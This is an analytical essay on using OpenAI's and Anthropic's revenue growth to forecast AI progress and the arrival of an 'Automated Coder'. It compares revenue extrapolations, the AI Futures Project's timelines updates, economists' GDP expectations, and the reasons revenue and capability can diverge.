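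AI revenue also doesn't have to equal world output before AI transforms the economy. Erdil estimates that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely, and assumes that AI will have automated all of that work when its annual revenue reaches the same amount. If revenue tripled every year from $105 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in under five years. But if customers paid only a tenth of the wages they saved, revenue would be just $2 trillion when all the work was automated, and it would reach that level about two years sooner. Setting a revenue threshold therefore requires a guess about how much of the value AI companies keep.

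In April 2025, Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue instead and got seven to eight years, but expected growth to slow and gave a median of about 20 years. One reason was that AI revenue per H100-equivalent had stayed at about $10,000 a year since ChatGPT's release, even though the models had become far more capable. Revenue had therefore grown only in proportion to computing capacity, an elasticity of about 1. Erdil based this estimate on rough industry-wide totals. At OpenAI alone, revenue per unit of capacity fell over the two years to the end of 2025.

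The supply of chips doesn't by itself rule out revenue tripling every year for six more years. If the world's computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year over that period, it would grow 244-fold while revenue grew 729-fold. Revenue per unit of capacity would have to triple, or the two companies would need a larger share of the chips. But it is hard to see who would pay for that much capacity unless AI had already spread through much of the economy.

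### Growth from better models and growth from adoption

You and Bye think the outcome depends partly on how much of the growth comes from wider adoption, which usually slows after a few years as the likely customers sign up. Growth from better models can continue as long as the models improve, if each new level of capability leads to further adoption.

Suppose a new generation of models comes out every year, and each opens a market three times as large as the last, worth $30 billion, $90 billion and then $270 billion a year. A third of each generation's customers adopt it each year for three years. After the third generation, the models stop improving.

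| Year | New market | Total revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 billion | $10 billion | |
| 2 | $90 billion | $50 billion | 5-fold |
| 3 | $270 billion | $180 billion | 3.6-fold |
| 4 | none | $300 billion | 1.7-fold |
| 5 | none | $390 billion | 1.3-fold |
| 6 | none | $390 billion | none |

Revenue more than doubles after progress has stopped. If a fourth generation had opened an $810 billion market, revenue in year 4 would have grown 3.2-fold. A forecaster who expected 3-fold growth could notice the difference within a year, but one who only checked whether revenue was still rising would not notice until year 6.

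You and Bye make a similar point about the real companies. If the companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and the models then stopped improving, You and Bye would still expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry. Whether revenue went much beyond that would depend on how many thresholds remained, such as AI that can take on large projects or office work outside programming.

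### From revenue to automated coding

Kokotajlo now makes forecasts with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added revenue to the group's forecasting model to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

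The revenue method has three steps:

1. Relate the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In past data, revenue has grown 10-fold for every 15 points.
2. Guess how much revenue the leading developer would have when it had just built an Automated Coder, and use the relationship to find the ECI score at that revenue.
3. Use the group's wider model to forecast when AI will reach that score, given trends in compute, research staff and the automation of research.

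Because the forecast uses ECI as an intermediate step, it responds to changes in the inputs. If companies built data centres more slowly, for instance, ECI and predicted revenue would rise more slowly. In August, the AI Futures Project put the best ECI score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. The past relationship between ECI and revenue would then imply 10-fold revenue growth a year, but the group expected growth to slow and used a median of 5-fold to 7-fold. If training compute grows 5-fold a year, that median implies an elasticity of revenue with respect to training compute between 1.0 and 1.2.

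Suppose an Automated Coder arrives when Anthropic's revenue reaches $1 trillion, and revenue grows 6-fold a year from $65 billion in July 2026. Revenue would take 1.5 years to rise the required 15-fold or so, which puts the Automated Coder in early 2028. If the right threshold were $10 trillion, it would arrive only 1.3 years later, so a poor guess about the threshold changes the forecast little as long as growth stays fast. At 2-fold growth a year, the same tenfold error would shift the date by 3.3 years.

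Even 5-fold annual growth may be too high. Anthropic's revenue grew about 10-fold a year as it caught up with OpenAI, but the method applies to the leading developer, which was OpenAI until early 2026. OpenAI's run rate grew about 3.8-fold in 2025. From the end of 2025 to the end of October 2026, the leader's run rate grew at about 5-fold a year, partly because Anthropic overtook OpenAI.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company uses to serve customers, and that it may not rise exponentially with ECI. The group gives more weight to a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimate was that AI doubled their speed in August 2026. The gain above normal speed would then double every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, so the gain would have to grow from 1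 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or until May 2028.

Both methods gave similar dates, as did a third based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same three people chose the parameters for all three methods, and the revenue and task-length methods rely on the same forecast of how capabilities will grow. The three forecasters also disagreed considerably after applying their own judgement. Assuming AI development went as fast as technically feasible, their median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

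### How earlier revenue forecasts turned out

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached $18 billion in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the actual figure was about $20 billion. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted combined revenue for the leading AI companies that was only about half the actual figure.

Extending the trend predicted OpenAI's revenue well. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (October 2025) projected that revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of that year, which it did. Epoch AI also projected that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. Reported figures show Anthropic already ahead around the end of March, although the companies' different accounting methods favour Anthropic.

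The companies' own revenue forecasts have been both too high and too low. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously*, report that Anthropic's "base case" for 2025 revenue was about $2 billion.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, OpenAI's run rate in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Anthropic, its own revenue in 2025 | about $2 billion | $4.5 billion |
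| OpenAI, its own run rate in November 2026 | a little over $60 billion | about $50 billion |

Most of these forecasts were too low for 2025, but revenue can beat a forecast even when capability doesn't. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. Although revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, they judged in February 2026 that overall progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, later revised to about 75 percent.

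### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to improve substantially without changing economic growth much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) surveyed economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US GDP growth of only 2.5 percent, compared with the 2.0 percent that official and private forecasters typically expect in the medium run.

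The survey's respondents also forecast what would happen if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It outperforms freelance programmers and paralegals, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person, so high running costs can't explain a small economic effect.

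Even in this scenario, economists expected GDP to grow only 3.5 percent a year, a rate that would double the economy in 20 years. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. In the combined expert forecasts, AI accounts for about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs.

Economists expected growth to stay close to its historical trend, citing slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, shortages of infrastructure and the slow effects of earlier technologies. Work that AI can't do may also limit growth. Suppose half of all working hours go to tasks that AI makes 100 times as productive, while the other half stay the same, and people want the two kinds of output in fixed proportions. Work that used to take 100 hours would then take 50.5, so the economy could produce about twice as much. If the change took 25 years,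 it would add 2.8 percentage points to annual growth.

This limit weakens as AI takes over the remaining tasks. In the rapid scenario there would be little work AI couldn't do, so an expectation of 3.5 percent growth must rest mainly on slow adoption, regulation and physical shortages. Some economists think much faster growth is possible. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also cite a Wharton projection that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5 percent in total by 2035.

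Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better forecasts of AI capability would therefore leave much of the disagreement unresolved.

The survey also suggests that GDP is a weak test of capability. If growth is 2.5 percent on the most likely path and 3.5 percent with rapid progress, the difference is smaller than the change in growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Forecasters would need years of data to tell which path the economy was on.

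### When revenue and capability diverge

Limited computing capacity can hold revenue down while models improve. When customers already want more than a company can serve, a better model can't increase sales much, although it may let the company raise prices. A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* predicted that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI with less compute only by taking chips from research or earning higher margins, and that its revenue growth might therefore slow. Anthropic did overtake OpenAI, and its growth slowed a few months later, but it had bought expensive short-term capacity in the meantime.

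A price war would have a similar effect if lower prices did little to increase demand. Price wars are less likely during a shortage, because a company that is already turning customers away gains nothing by cutting prices. A forecaster could detect a price war by checking whether usage kept rising while revenue fell.

Revenue can also grow because a company puts more effort into selling. FutureSearch, which contributed to the revenue forecast in *AI 2027*, disagreed with the scenario partly because commercial success might matter more to AI companies than the race to build human-level AI. It noted that OpenAI had talked more about growing its consumer revenue. A company that prioritized commercial success could report excellent sales while its research slowed.

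The most serious problem is that companies don't sell everything their models produce. When a developer uses its best model to improve the next one, the work earns no revenue until the new model goes on sale. If the developer moves chips from serving customers to this work, revenue can even fall while progress speeds up.

Revenue growth may have begun to diverge from the pace of AI progress in 2026. Growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue slowed sharply between August and the end of October, but METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

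In November, mainly because of this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now thought AI that could replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They based this on the pace of progress, staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, and the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated. None of the methods in their summary used revenue, although they had added it to their model only three months earlier. If METR is right about the acceleration, the faster progress will affect Anthropic's revenue only once the company sells the resulting models and has enough chips to run them.
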